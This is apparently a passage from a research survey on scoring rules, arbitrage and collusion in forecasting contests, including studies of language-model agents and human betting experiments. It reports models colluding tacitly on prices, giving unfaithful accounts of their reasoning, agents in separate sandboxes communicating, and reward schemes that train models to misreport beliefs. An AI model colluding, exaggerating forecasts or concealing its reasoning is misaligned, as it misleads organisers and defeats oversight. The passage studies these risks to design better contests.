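Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could exclude arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close with a rule that works if all reports stay at least some distance *ε* away from 0 and 1. Let *T* be the sum of all *n* reports minus *n*/2. A contestant who reports *y*ᵢ receives

*T*ᵏ + *k*(*x* − *y*ᵢ)*T*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is an even number. For a contestant acting alone, this is a strictly proper score. But the total paid to any group depends only on the sum of its reports, so moving from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.7 changes nothing. If *k* is greater than (*n* + 2)/(2*ε*), raising the sum increases the group's total when the event happens and lowers it when it doesn't. No change can then help the group under both outcomes.

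The resulting incentive is very uneven. With five contestants and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, *k* has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. But when the five reports average 0.6, every payment is smaller than a billionth. Scaling the formula down to fit a budget would leave almost no reward for accuracy in ordinary cases like this. The payments also don't show which contestant is the better forecaster, because the difference between any two contestants' payments is the same whether or not the event happens.

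Freeman and colleagues offer a more practical rule that gives up strict honesty. It pays a contestant mainly for being on the right side of 0.5, which excludes arbitrage but doesn't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. They therefore add a small payment to everyone based on the score of the median report. The honest report is then the only one that no other report always matches or beats. But a contestant that believes 0.9 gains by reporting 0.9 rather than 0.99 only when its report could affect the median, so the rule does little to discourage outliers from exaggerating.

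Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found strictly proper rules that exclude arbitrage without restricting the reports. Call a contestant's report minus *x* its error. For a yes-or-no event, and on the same scale as the Brier reward, each contestant receives

(sum of rivals' errors)² − (own error)² + *a* × (average probability the rivals gave to the actual outcome),

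where *a* is a small negative number. (A large enough positive number also works.) Only the middle term depends on the contestant's own report, and it is the Brier penalty, so honesty is best for anyone acting alone.

To see how the formula stops collusion, let *E* be the sum of everyone's errors and *e* the contestant's own error. The first two terms equal

(*E* − *e*)² − *e*² = *E*(*E* − 2*e*).

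A group's total again depends only on the sum of its members' reports. If a third contestant reports 0.7, the forecasters at 0.6 and 0.8 together receive about 0.54 if the event happens and 2.94 if it doesn't, and they receive the same if both report 0.7. The last term ensures that any change in the sum of their reports lowers their total under at least one outcome. Without that term, two contestants could still collude when all the others gave some outcome a probability of zero.

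### Collusion that pays on average

A serious drawback of Neyman and Roughgarden's rule is that the contestants earn more as a group when their forecasts are further from the truth. Ignoring the small last term, the organiser pays them (*n* − 2)*E*² in total. Neyman's thesis considers a group whose members are all certain that an event will happen. They expect almost nothing if they report this honestly, but if three such forecasters all report 0, each expects a payment of about 3. They would earn less than by being honest if the event didn't happen, so this isn't strictly arbitrage, but they think that outcome is impossible.

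Neyman calls a joint misreport "expected arbitrage" if no member thinks it will lower the group's expected total payoff and at least one thinks it will raise that total. He proves that the members can then divide the payoff so that none expects to do worse than by reporting honestly and at least one expects to do better.

Two models can gain by misreporting together even when they aren't certain of the outcome. Suppose two models believe 0.9 and a third reports 0.5. Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, the first two expect a combined payment of 0.86 if they report honestly and 2.30 if they both report 0. A developer who trained the pair on their combined reward would be training them to report the opposite of what they believe. The older competitive rule is much safer in this case, because two models with the same belief maximize their combined payment by reporting it. It is therefore the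 better choice for copies of one model with the same information, even though it permits arbitrage between contestants who disagree.

Neyman left open whether any strictly proper rule excludes expected arbitrage. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes two randomized rules that do. One pairs the contestants at random after they report and scores each by its own Brier score minus its partner's. The other arranges them in a random circle and subtracts from each contestant's Brier score that of the contestant before it.

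Neither method prevents collusion. Suppose the forecasters at 0.6 and 0.8 enter the paired version with two others, and both report 0.7. If they are drawn against each other, their payments sum to zero, as they would if both were honest. Otherwise each faces an outsider, and their total is 0.02 higher than if they had reported honestly, whatever the outcome. Edwards's proof covers only colluders who are drawn against each other. In the circle, the colluders can lose on some draws, but they gain 0.013 on average under either outcome. In both versions, the average payment over all possible draws equals the payment under the competitive rule. The paper has been listed as withdrawn since 25 November 2024, and Neyman's question still has no accepted answer.

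Neyman and Roughgarden's rule doesn't balance the organiser's budget when there are more than two contestants. In a slide presentation of their work, Freeman and colleagues ask whether a balanced budget might make it impossible to combine strict honesty with freedom from arbitrage.

### A fixed prize shared by two

When two models split a fixed prize in proportion to the probability each gave to the actual outcome, collusion can't raise their total. They may still agree to submit forecasts that give the organiser no information. Suppose both assign an event a probability of 0.9. In equilibrium, both report 0.9 and each gets half the prize, but each also gets half if both report 0.5.

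Either model can gain by breaking such a pact. If one keeps to 0.5 and the other puts everything on the event, the defector's expected share of the prize is 0.9 × 1/1.5 = 0.6 and its partner's is 0.4. Repeating the contest doesn't by itself make the pact stable. Cartels usually deter cheating by threatening to return to competition, but here honest competition gives each model an expected half of the prize, the same as the pact. A model that reports the true probability has an expected share of at least half whatever its rival does, so a defector can gain in one round and still expect as much in later rounds as the pact would have given it.

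The threat does work if the pact saves effort. Suppose both models believe 0.5 until they do some research, which costs 2% of the prize and reveals that the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. They agree to skip the research. A defector who does it anyway gains, on average, 8% of the prize on the first event. If its rival then starts doing research too, each nets an average of 48% of the prize per event instead of 50%. These later losses outweigh the gain if the defector gives each event more than 80% of the weight of the one before, so two patient models could keep such a pact going.

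Copies of one model could collude without any threats. If a model expects its copy to match whatever forecast it gives, it expects half the prize regardless, so it has no incentive to be accurate. Training can avoid this by treating the copy's forecast as fixed, as Hudson did with the detached copies.

With three or more contestants, a group could collude to take a larger share of the prize from outsiders. But the group's share depends only on the sum of its reports, so its members gain nothing by averaging them. Shifting probability towards one outcome lowers the group's share if the other occurs, as long as the outsiders give both outcomes some probability. Collusion can even reduce exaggeration. If two models believe 0.9 and a third reports 0.5, the two do best to report 1 when each acts alone, but 0.875 when they maximise their joint share, because each then takes into account that a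 higher report reduces its partner's share if the outcome is "yes".

### Language models that keep prices high

Most experiments on collusion between language models concern prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the prompt altered the prices substantially. When sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, it is called tacit collusion.

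How well collusion survives depends on the contestants. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had versions of the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compete as sellers. They started from the folk theorem, a game theory result that tacit collusion can last only if the players care enough about future profits. Two sellers whose prompts told them to maximise long-run profits priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of the two pursued only immediate profits, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Three patient sellers priced 36% above the competitive level, but four priced only 11% above it and five 3%.

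Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced collusion, and prices were still 21% too high. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's lead. Models of different sizes may not compete in a forecasting contest either. Differences in the models' data weakened collusion more, but Hudson's guarantee for forecasts that influence decisions requires rivals with the same information. A contest designed to stop models from steering decisions may therefore be more exposed to collusion.

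Collusion also depends on whether contestants can communicate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied simulated markets in which buyers and sellers both post offers. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Preventing contestants from communicating may be difficult. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated.

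Optimisation can strengthen collusion even when agents exchange no messages. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), software repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts to increase profits. These agents settled on more stable prices than agents with ordinary prompts, and their collusion carried over to new markets.

#### High prices without a cartel

High prices alone don't prove that the agents have a strategy for keeping them high. A cartel holds together because its members punish anyone who cheats. Fish and colleagues found signs of such punishment in the agents' written plans and in how their prices moved together. Tran and Yu tested for it more directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did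 in the original.

Of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished the price cut. The others mostly followed rules that didn't depend on the market, such as anchoring on the size of the currency unit, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. In a related result described in the survey, the most collusive model was open about its aim to cooperate but gave unfaithful accounts of its reasoning. Organisers therefore can't rely on reading the models' reasoning to detect collusion.

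Tran and Yu also trained small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive price and ignored their rivals. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Those trained against a cheater learned to match its price cuts, and in four of nine runs they could then enforce high prices among themselves. Larger models might discover strategies that these rarely tried.

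The pricing results apply better to some forecasting contests than to others. Two sellers can both profit from high prices because their customers pay more. Colluding forecasters can likewise gain at the organiser's expense under solo scoring, or at the honest contestants' expense under the competitive rule with three or more contestants. Two models that share a fixed prize cannot both gain by colluding, because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

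### Agreement without collusion

Models can also submit similar forecasts because they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

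Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested how this affects betting. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Whether one copy was wrong had a correlation of 0.70 with whether another was. With *N* agents and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent forecasters that would carry the same information is roughly

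*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%, and using 40 copies didn't help. Across different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

Much of the similarity came from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. With this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the similarity.

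Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome and both forecasters face the same outcome. On a series of fair coin tosses, a forecaster who always says 0.5 and another who picks 0.4 or 0.6 at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.98. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions, and concluded that the three behave like a single noisy forecaster, but the shared outcomes could account for some of that correlation.

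Comparing the forecasts directly avoids this problem. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this for 113 Metaculus questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. Replacing Grok 4 in the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. On this scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

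Shared errors can weaken a contest even without collusion. If every model is overconfident by the same amount, the competitive rule pays them all zero, and the payments don't reveal the error. Each model would still gain by correcting its own forecast, but a ranking of the models doesn't show that any of them is calibrated. An organiser who sees ten identical forecasts also can't tell whether the models colluded or learned the same things. However, models with similar forecasts gain little by averaging them. A pair at 0.68 and 0.72 would gain only 0.0008 under solo Brier scoring.

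### What remains untested in forecasting contests

These experiments don't show whether language models would discover the averaging trick in a forecasting contest, or keep to it if they did. Luo and colleagues' guarantee of honesty for their wagering contest covers only what each model gains by itself, so it doesn't show whether a group could gain by colluding.

A direct test would give several models different evidence about events with known probabilities, then vary whether they can exchange messages and whether they share their rewards. It could also adapt Tran and Yu's method by forcing one model to break from a joint forecast and recording how the others respond. Tacit collusion may be harder here than in a market, because sellers only need to keep prices high, while forecasters who want a riskless gain have to know roughly what the others believe. A pact to report 0.5 doesn't require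 that knowledge, and two models could arrive at it without communicating.

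## Laboratory experiments with people

The theorems about contests assume that every contestant works out its best report and gives it. People may do neither, so economists have tested several kinds of contest in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the true probabilities and controls what each participant knows. (Worked figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

### The proportional prize against solo scoring

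Peeters and Wolk made the most direct comparison, testing 240 people at Maastricht University between 2014 and 2018. In each of twenty rounds, participants watched a line move randomly up and down from zero until it hit one of two boundaries or time ran out. Before each round, they divided 100 units among eleven possible results. Ten were time intervals in which the line might hit a boundary, each with a probability between 1% and 10%. The eleventh, with a probability of 33%, was that the line would hit neither boundary.

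Peeters and Wolk paid 48 participants a Brier reward. The other 192 played in pairs that stayed the same throughout. In half of the pairs, the players split 200 points in proportion to the units each had put on the actual result. In the other half, the player who had put more units on the actual result took all 200. An honest solo forecaster who knew the probabilities would earn an average of 100 points a round, half the pairs' prize.

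Under each scheme, half the participants knew the true probabilities and knew that everyone else did too, as the equilibrium theorem requires. The other half had to learn the probabilities by watching the line. The instructions didn't say that honest forecasts paid best, but the solo forecasters could see on screen what they would earn from each result as they moved their units around.

Peeters and Wolk measured accuracy by the Hellinger distance between a forecast *x* and the true probabilities *p*:

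√[½ Σⱼ (√*x*ⱼ − √*p*ⱼ)²].

The distance is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if the forecast puts all the units on results that can't occur. A forecaster who ignored all the evidence and spread the units evenly would score about 0.26. Peeters and Wolk averaged the two forecasts in each pair before measuring the distance, and they put the solo forecasters into random pairs so that averaging would help them as much as the others.

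| Average distance from the true probabilities | Solo Brier scoring | Proportional prize | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities known | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.221 |
| Probabilities known, forecasts averaged over rounds | 0.191 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Probabilities learned | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.313 |
| Probabilities learned, forecasts averaged over rounds | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.280 |

When participants knew the probabilities, the proportional prize did significantly better than either alternative. Participants who were scored alone had no rival to outguess, yet their reports were surprisingly poor, hardly closer to the known probabilities than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome.

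Theory predicts that players will randomise in the winner-take-all version, so their forecasts in a single round may not reflect what they know. Peeters and Wolk therefore also averaged each pair's forecasts over the rounds before measuring the distance. The proportional prize still beat solo scoring, but its overall lead over winner-take-all was no longer statistically significant.

When participants had to learn the probabilities, the three schemes did not differ significantly over all twenty rounds. In the last ten, winner-take-all did worse than the other two. After the correction for randomised play, solo scoring did slightly better than the proportional prize (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because Peeters and Wolk made many comparisons and found no significant difference between these two schemes in either half of the experiment alone.

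#### Honest reports and what people believed

After the last round, Peeters and Wolk asked the participants who had learned the probabilities to state their beliefs, and paid them separately for accuracy. The average distance between these beliefs and what participants had reported was 0.159 under solo scoring, 0.241 under the proportional prize and 0.332 under winner-take-all, and all the differences were significant. So solo scoring drew the most honest reports, though they weren't more accurate than those from the proportional prize. The comparison is a little rough under every scheme, because it sets beliefs stated at the end against average reports from the last ten rounds.

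The contests didn't produce significantly better beliefs either. The distance between beliefs and the true probabilities was 0.263 under solo scoring, 0.268 under the proportional prize and 0.306 under winner-take-all. Peeters and Wolk had suggested that the joy of winning might make people think harder, but any extra thought didn't make their beliefs significantly more accurate.

Peeters and Wolk also did not test the proportional prize where it should do the most harm, which is when rivals' information differs in the way that leads model A to exaggerate from 0.9 to 1. All their participants saw the same lines in the same order, so rivals had similar evidence.

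### Flat payoffs

Peeters and Wolk attribute the poor results of solo scoring mainly to how little participants lost by making mistakes. Under the Brier reward, moving one unit away from the best allocation lowered the expected payoff by 0.0173 points out of 100. They calculate that the same mistake could lower it by up to 0.5075 points in the proportional contest. Participants earned about 15 euros over the twenty rounds, excluding the show-up fee, so the solo forecaster's mistake cost roughly a hundredth of a cent.

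The gap between these two figures exaggerates the usual difference. A player would lose 0.5075 points by moving the only unit on the result with a 1% chance to the one with a 33% chance. Moving a unit between any two of the other results loses about 0.03 to 0.10 points, two to six times as much as under solo scoring. A large error, such as spreading the units evenly, loses about twice as much in the contest against an honest rival (12 points) as under solo scoring (6 points).

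Peeters and Wolk acknowledge that the contest's payoffs are fairly flat too. They didn't run a version with larger solo rewards, which would have tested the explanation directly. They argue against another explanation, that solo forecasters were avoiding risk. A cautious forecaster who knows the probabilities should settle on one allocation, but the solo forecasters changed theirs from round to round more than the players in the proportional contest did.

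Luck may also have made it harder to learn from solo scores. An honest solo forecaster who knew the probabilities would earn from 74 to 129 points in a round, depending on the result, while two honest players in the proportional contest would each earn exactly 100 every round. A participant who changed an allocation after a bad round could therefore have been reacting to chance, and this would have happened more often under solo scoring.

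Flatness is less of a problem for a developer training a model, who can multiply the model's reward by thirty without spending more money, whereas paying people thirty times as much is expensive. The log score also punishes errors about rare events more severely, as the proportional prize does, but it doesn't require a rival. Multiplying the reward doesn't reduce the effect of luck, because it magnifies good and bad luck as well. Subtracting another forecast's score on the same question can reduce it, but this doesn't require a contest, because the other forecast could be a fixed one, such as the historical frequency.

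If a developer just describes the payment in a prompt, the flatness of the formula matters only if the model reasons about it, for example by concluding that a small exaggeration would barely lower its expected payment.

### Betting pools with scattered information

Bettors in a parimutuel pool can usually watch the odds change before they decide. As a forecasting tool, a pool is mainly useful for combining information spread among different people. *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 2003) tested whether pools do this in a simpler and a more complex setting.

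In the complex setting, a computer chose one of six equally likely letters. Each bettor then saw three random draws from an urn with five balls for the winning letter and two for each of the others. Someone who drew the same letter three times should give it a probability of 76%, while someone who drew three different letters should give each of them 24%. A group that pooled its draws could usually identify the winning letter.

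Plott and colleagues found that the pools combined information in both settings. In the simpler one, the odds best fit a model in which bettors learn from the market and the market reflects their combined information. In the complex one, models in which bettors rely on their own information fit better. Bluffing and waiting hindered the sharing of information. A bettor who waits can learn from the others' bets without revealing anything, and one who bluffs by betting early on the wrong letter may mislead the rest.

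It seems odd that a market would combine information if everyone in it uses only their own. The original data are lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, ran a similar experiment with 109 students. They explain the puzzle with two bettors who have equal budgets and opposite evidence about two events. The odds are even if each bets everything on the event their own evidence favours, and also if they learn from each other and each splits their money equally between the events. An observer who sees only the odds therefore can't tell which happened.

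The individual bets showed that people learned from the market. They placed about a third of their money on letters other than the one their own evidence made most likely. Their bets followed the market odds more closely than their private draws, especially in later rounds. The final odds were closer than the average opinion before betting to the forecast that everyone's combined evidence would justify, but the best-informed person's initial belief was closer still.

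An organiser can learn only a limited amount about each contestant from a betting pool, because a bettor's allocation mixes private evidence, inferences from the odds and guesses about what others will do. To get each AI model's own probability, an organiser would do better to collect sealed forecasts, which also prevents waiting and bluffing.

### Making people bet early

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tried to improve the betting pool instead. In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) kept the six letters and the urn but made two changes. The price of a ticket rose from 90 to 210 units of experimental money during the two minutes of betting, so betting late cost more. In some rounds, the researchers also published the closing odds without naming the winner, then opened a second pool on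 the same letter with a separate pot.

In the ordinary rounds with rising prices, the letter with the most bets won about 71% of the time. A student who had drawn one letter exactly twice would have been right 51% of the time by choosing it, and someone who could see every student's draws would have been right 98% of the time. So the odds contained much more information than a typical bettor had, but far from all the information in the room.

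The second pool addressed the tendency of racetrack bettors to put too much on longshots. In the first pools, the three least popular letters attracted about 10% of the bets but won only 3 of 90 rounds. In the second pools, the difference between their share of bets and their share of wins was no longer statistically significant, and the favourite attracted 73% of the bets and won 71% of the time. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from bets placed before the odds have settled, not from the way people think about small probabilities.

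That conclusion is too strong for the data. In the second pools, the three least popular letters still attracted 6% of the bets, and they won none of the 42 rounds. If their true chance had been 6%, the probability of seeing no wins would have been about 7%, so the bias may have disappeared or just become smaller. The comparison with the original design is also unclear, because bettors in the redesigned pools put significantly more money on the favourite, but the pools weren't significantly better at picking the winner.

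*The Design and Testing of Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Roust and Plott, 2005) describes another redesign with two stages of betting. On average, its predictions were closer to what all the available information would justify. It also produced fewer "mirages", in which the market settles on a badly wrong answer.

### Betting and scoring together

An organiser can combine the two kinds of payment. *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports an experiment in which groups of eight people bet in turn on which of two colours was correct. Each bettor saw the earlier bets and a private clue that was right 75% of the time. Some groups only bet. In others, the bettors also stated probabilities before each bet and received a Brier-type reward for them. In a third arrangement, one group bet while a separate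 group of observers stated probabilities.

Koessler and colleagues measured how much of the available information the final odds reflected, on a scale from 0% for random betting to 100% for betting with access to all the earlier clues. The odds reflected 50% when people only bet, 53% when others observed the bettors, and 68% when the bettors also stated probabilities. All four groups that both bet and stated probabilities outperformed every other group. Bettors who had to state a probability were less likely to bet on the unpopular colour when their own clue pointed against it.

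Betting also seemed to improve the stated probabilities. The average forecast of a group that also bet was 0.09 away from the probability that the clues justified, compared with 0.20 for a group of observers. Some of this difference arose because the two groups watched different bets. But even when the clues and earlier bets were identical, those who bet earned about 10% more from their forecasts than observers did.

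This is better evidence than Peeters and Wolk's that a contest makes people think harder, but rivalry may not be the cause. A stated probability could earn at most 15 cents, while a winning bet paid at least 6 euros if the experimenters selected that round for payment. People may have been more attentive simply because more money was at stake. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to offer observers equally large rewards for accuracy alone.

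### A poll with a shared reward

Three people make a very small market, and in a complicated setting they may forecast better if they don't compete. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008; published in 2010 as *Prediction Markets*) compared four ways for groups of three Caltech students to forecast coin flips. Each student saw a few earlier flips. The simple setting had two possible outcomes, and the complex one had eight, the combinations of three flips with related probabilities.

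In the double auction, the students traded contracts as on a stock exchange. In the parimutuel pool, they placed bets as at a racecourse. With the market scoring rule, a public forecast began with equal probabilities, and any student could change it and earn the resulting improvement in its log score. In the iterated poll, all three students submitted forecasts, saw the average and revised their answers, for five rounds in total. Healy and colleagues paid all three according to the log score of the final average.

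| Average distance from the forecast that the group's combined information justified | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Parimutuel pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With two outcomes, the poll and the double auction did equally well. With eight, the poll did significantly better than the double auction and the parimutuel pool, but not significantly better than the market scoring rule. Even so, the poll beat a simple baseline forecast in only 31% of the eight-outcome rounds, and the double auction never beat the baseline.

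Healy and colleagues offer several explanations. The students in the poll shared a reward, so they had no reason to mislead each other. In the double auction, 14 traders moved the forecast away from what the combined information justified and later moved it back, while 3 participants did so in the poll. This may have been bluffing, although a confused trader could produce the same pattern. Averaging the poll's forecasts also limited the damage one poor forecaster could do. In the auction, trading concentrated on a few of the eight contracts, and the others stayed badly priced.

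Another possible reason is that the experimenters paid for the rewards in the poll and the market scoring rule, while the double auction and the parimutuel pool only moved money between the students. A student betting against other students has reason to worry that they know more. The students placed no parimutuel bets in 9 of the 32 complex rounds. A developer can avoid this problem by requiring every model to bet, so the experiment probably makes a parimutuel contest between models look worse than it would be.

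The poll has a weakness that matters more for models that don't revise their beliefs. Suppose Healy and colleagues' rule rewards models A and B for the accuracy of their average forecast, and A believes the probability is 0.9 while B believes it is 0.5. If B reports 0.5, A's best response is to report 1, which brings the average as close as possible to 0.9. B can then bring the average back to 0.5 by reporting 0. These reports are an equilibrium, and neither matches the model's belief. A shared reward works well when the forecasters learn from each other and end up agreeing, but the organiser can't tell from it which of them is better.

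### From students to models

Several of these studies are small. Healy and colleagues tested each method on only 32 rounds per setting, and rounds played by the same group aren't independent. An influential 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, who reported that markets combine scattered information, also relied on only a few observations. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) describes a larger experiment that largely failed to reproduce their results, although markets with a different combination of features did combine information reliably.

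Students also differ from trained models in how they respond to small gains. In Peeters and Wolk's experiment, model A's gain from exaggerating its forecast to 1 would have been about one point, worth less than a cent. That is too little to tempt most students, but training could still reinforce the exaggeration. A proportional contest that keeps people fairly honest could therefore train models to exaggerate.

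Students did badly under solo scoring even when they knew the probabilities, perhaps because they didn't understand the formula or didn't think it was worth the effort. Neither would be an obstacle when training a model. The experiments with people therefore probably make the proportional prize look better, relative to solo scoring, than it would be for training models.

Findings that depend on what each participant knows are more likely to carry over to AI forecasters. For example, bettors gain by waiting in any pool with visible odds and fixed ticket prices, whether they are students or programs that maximise their winnings. Students' mistakes are a poor guide to the mistakes a model will make when it only reads about a contest in its prompt.

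## Field tests with people

Outside the laboratory, people bring their own knowledge of customers, horses or foreign governments. But nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to judge the forecasts by what happened. (Worked figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

### Betting on sales at Intel

Inside a large company, the people who know most about future sales rarely write the sales forecast. Hewlett-Packard set up internal markets to predict its sales, and *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) reports that these markets did better than the firm's usual methods. At the chip maker Intel, information from customers passed up through sales, marketing and planning teams, and the company said it was often biased. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) describes a later, long-running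 test at Intel of a betting pool that grew out of laboratory experiments.

The pool divides the range of possible sales into intervals. Participants spend a budget on tickets and place them on the intervals they think likely. Once sales are known, the tickets on the correct interval share the reward. If an interval holds 300 of the 1,000 tickets, its forecast probability is 30%. The ticket shares across all intervals give the company a probability distribution instead of a single sales figure. The pool resembles a proportional-prize contest, except that participants can respond to the group's forecast as it develops.

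Ticket prices rise over time, as in the Caltech experiments. Someone who waits until the price has doubled can buy only half as many tickets, so waiting is worthwhile only if the information gained in the meantime more than doubles the expected value of each ticket.

The pool's forecasts were most accurate at short horizons and for direct sales channels, and they often beat Intel's internal forecast. An earlier version of the paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), reports that they did so 59% of the time. This lead is modest, and it would take about 120 independent comparisons to distinguish it statistically from an even split. Sales forecasts for neighbouring months tend to share errors, so the comparisons may not be independent.

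In 2007, Intel's Jay Hopman described what was probably an early stage of the same programme in a company journal. According to excerpts in *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, a post on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, the pilots had been running for about 18 months, and their forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones, with up to 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts fell within 2.7% of actual sales. The official errors were only a few percent, so 20% less error would mean, say, 2.4% instead of 3%.

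Hopman acknowledged that the two sets of forecasts were not independent. In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the official forecasters could see the pool's prices, or whether the pool's participants could see the official forecast. If each group could see the other's forecasts, the comparison could understate what the pool contributed, or credit it with information that came from the official forecast.

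Hopman attributed the results to anonymity, rewards, averaging and feedback on past performance. Any of these could help without competition. A salesperson who skews a forecast to please a manager has less reason to do so if the forecast is anonymous, whether the reward is a share of a pool or an individual Brier payment. Intel's test compared the pool with ordinary office forecasting, so it can't show whether individual payments would have worked as well.

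Court, Gillen, McKenzie and Plott (2015) tested a similar pool in *Two Information Aggregation Mechanisms for Predicting the Opening Weekend Box Office Revenues of Films*. Film-school students bet on how much new films would earn on their opening weekend in Australia. The predicted distributions were statistically indistinguishable from actual revenues, except for art-house films. The students may have known less about those, and a pool can't combine information that none of its members has. Court and co-authors also tried a mechanism for cases where an organiser can't reward accuracy, in which the students guessed one another's guesses. Its predictions were also good, and contained information that the betting pool's did not.

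### Favourites and long shots at the racetrack

Racetracks offer much more data on calibration. Freeman and Pennock cite several studies, going back to the 1970s, that found parimutuel odds give accurate and well-calibrated forecasts overall.

The exception is the favourite-longshot bias. Favourites win more often than their share of the money implies, and long shots win less often. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* traces the evidence back to a 1949 study by Richard Griffith. It also notes that no bookmaker could build the bias into a pool's odds, because the bets alone determine them.

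Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured the bias in American horse races in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost 61%. These losses include the track's commission. If the commission is 18%, they imply that a favourite with 30% of the money wins about 35% of the time, while a horse at 100 to 1, with about 0.8% of the money, wins only about 0.4% of the time.

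The long shot wins half as often as its share implies, so its relative error is larger than the favourite's. But its absolute error is less than half a percentage point, compared with about five points for the favourite. A pool can therefore have a low expected calibration error and still be badly wrong about rare events.

#### Competing explanations

Some explanations concern the bettors' psychology. People may enjoy risk, or they may overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers compared the two using bets on combinations of horses, and found that misperceived probabilities fitted the prices better than a love of risk.

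Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Noise, Information and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, offer an explanation that needs no such mistakes. In their model, bettors have private information but must bet before they can see the final pool. Suppose ten people each receive a clue about a two-horse race that starts out even, and each clue is right 70% of the time. Each person backs the horse their own clue favours. If seven choose one horse and three choose the other, the first horse has 70% of the money, but seven clues against three give it a 97% chance of winning. Everyone would like to move their money to the favourite after seeing the final odds, but by then the betting has closed.

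The bias can also go the other way. If each clue were right only 51% of the time, the same seven-to-three split would justify a probability of only 54%, so the favourite would have too much money on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the direction of the bias depends on how much private information there is relative to noise. Lotto is the extreme case because nobody has information about the draw, and popular numbers pay less because more winners share the prize.

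Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, instead blame the broker who runs the betting. The broker earns a fee on every trade, but people who agree about what a bet is worth have no reason to trade. In their model, the broker deceives gullible traders, better-informed traders profit by betting against them, and the broker collects fees from both.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and they have different implications for AI forecasters. A program that represents small probabilities correctly would avoid the psychological mistakes but could still produce the bias if it has to bet before seeing the final odds. The Caltech experiments in which a second pool reduced the bias fit the timing explanation better than a fixed misperception. Differences in belief can also produce the bias, as in Brown and Lin's analysis, even if every contestant can see the odds.

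### When misreporting would have paid

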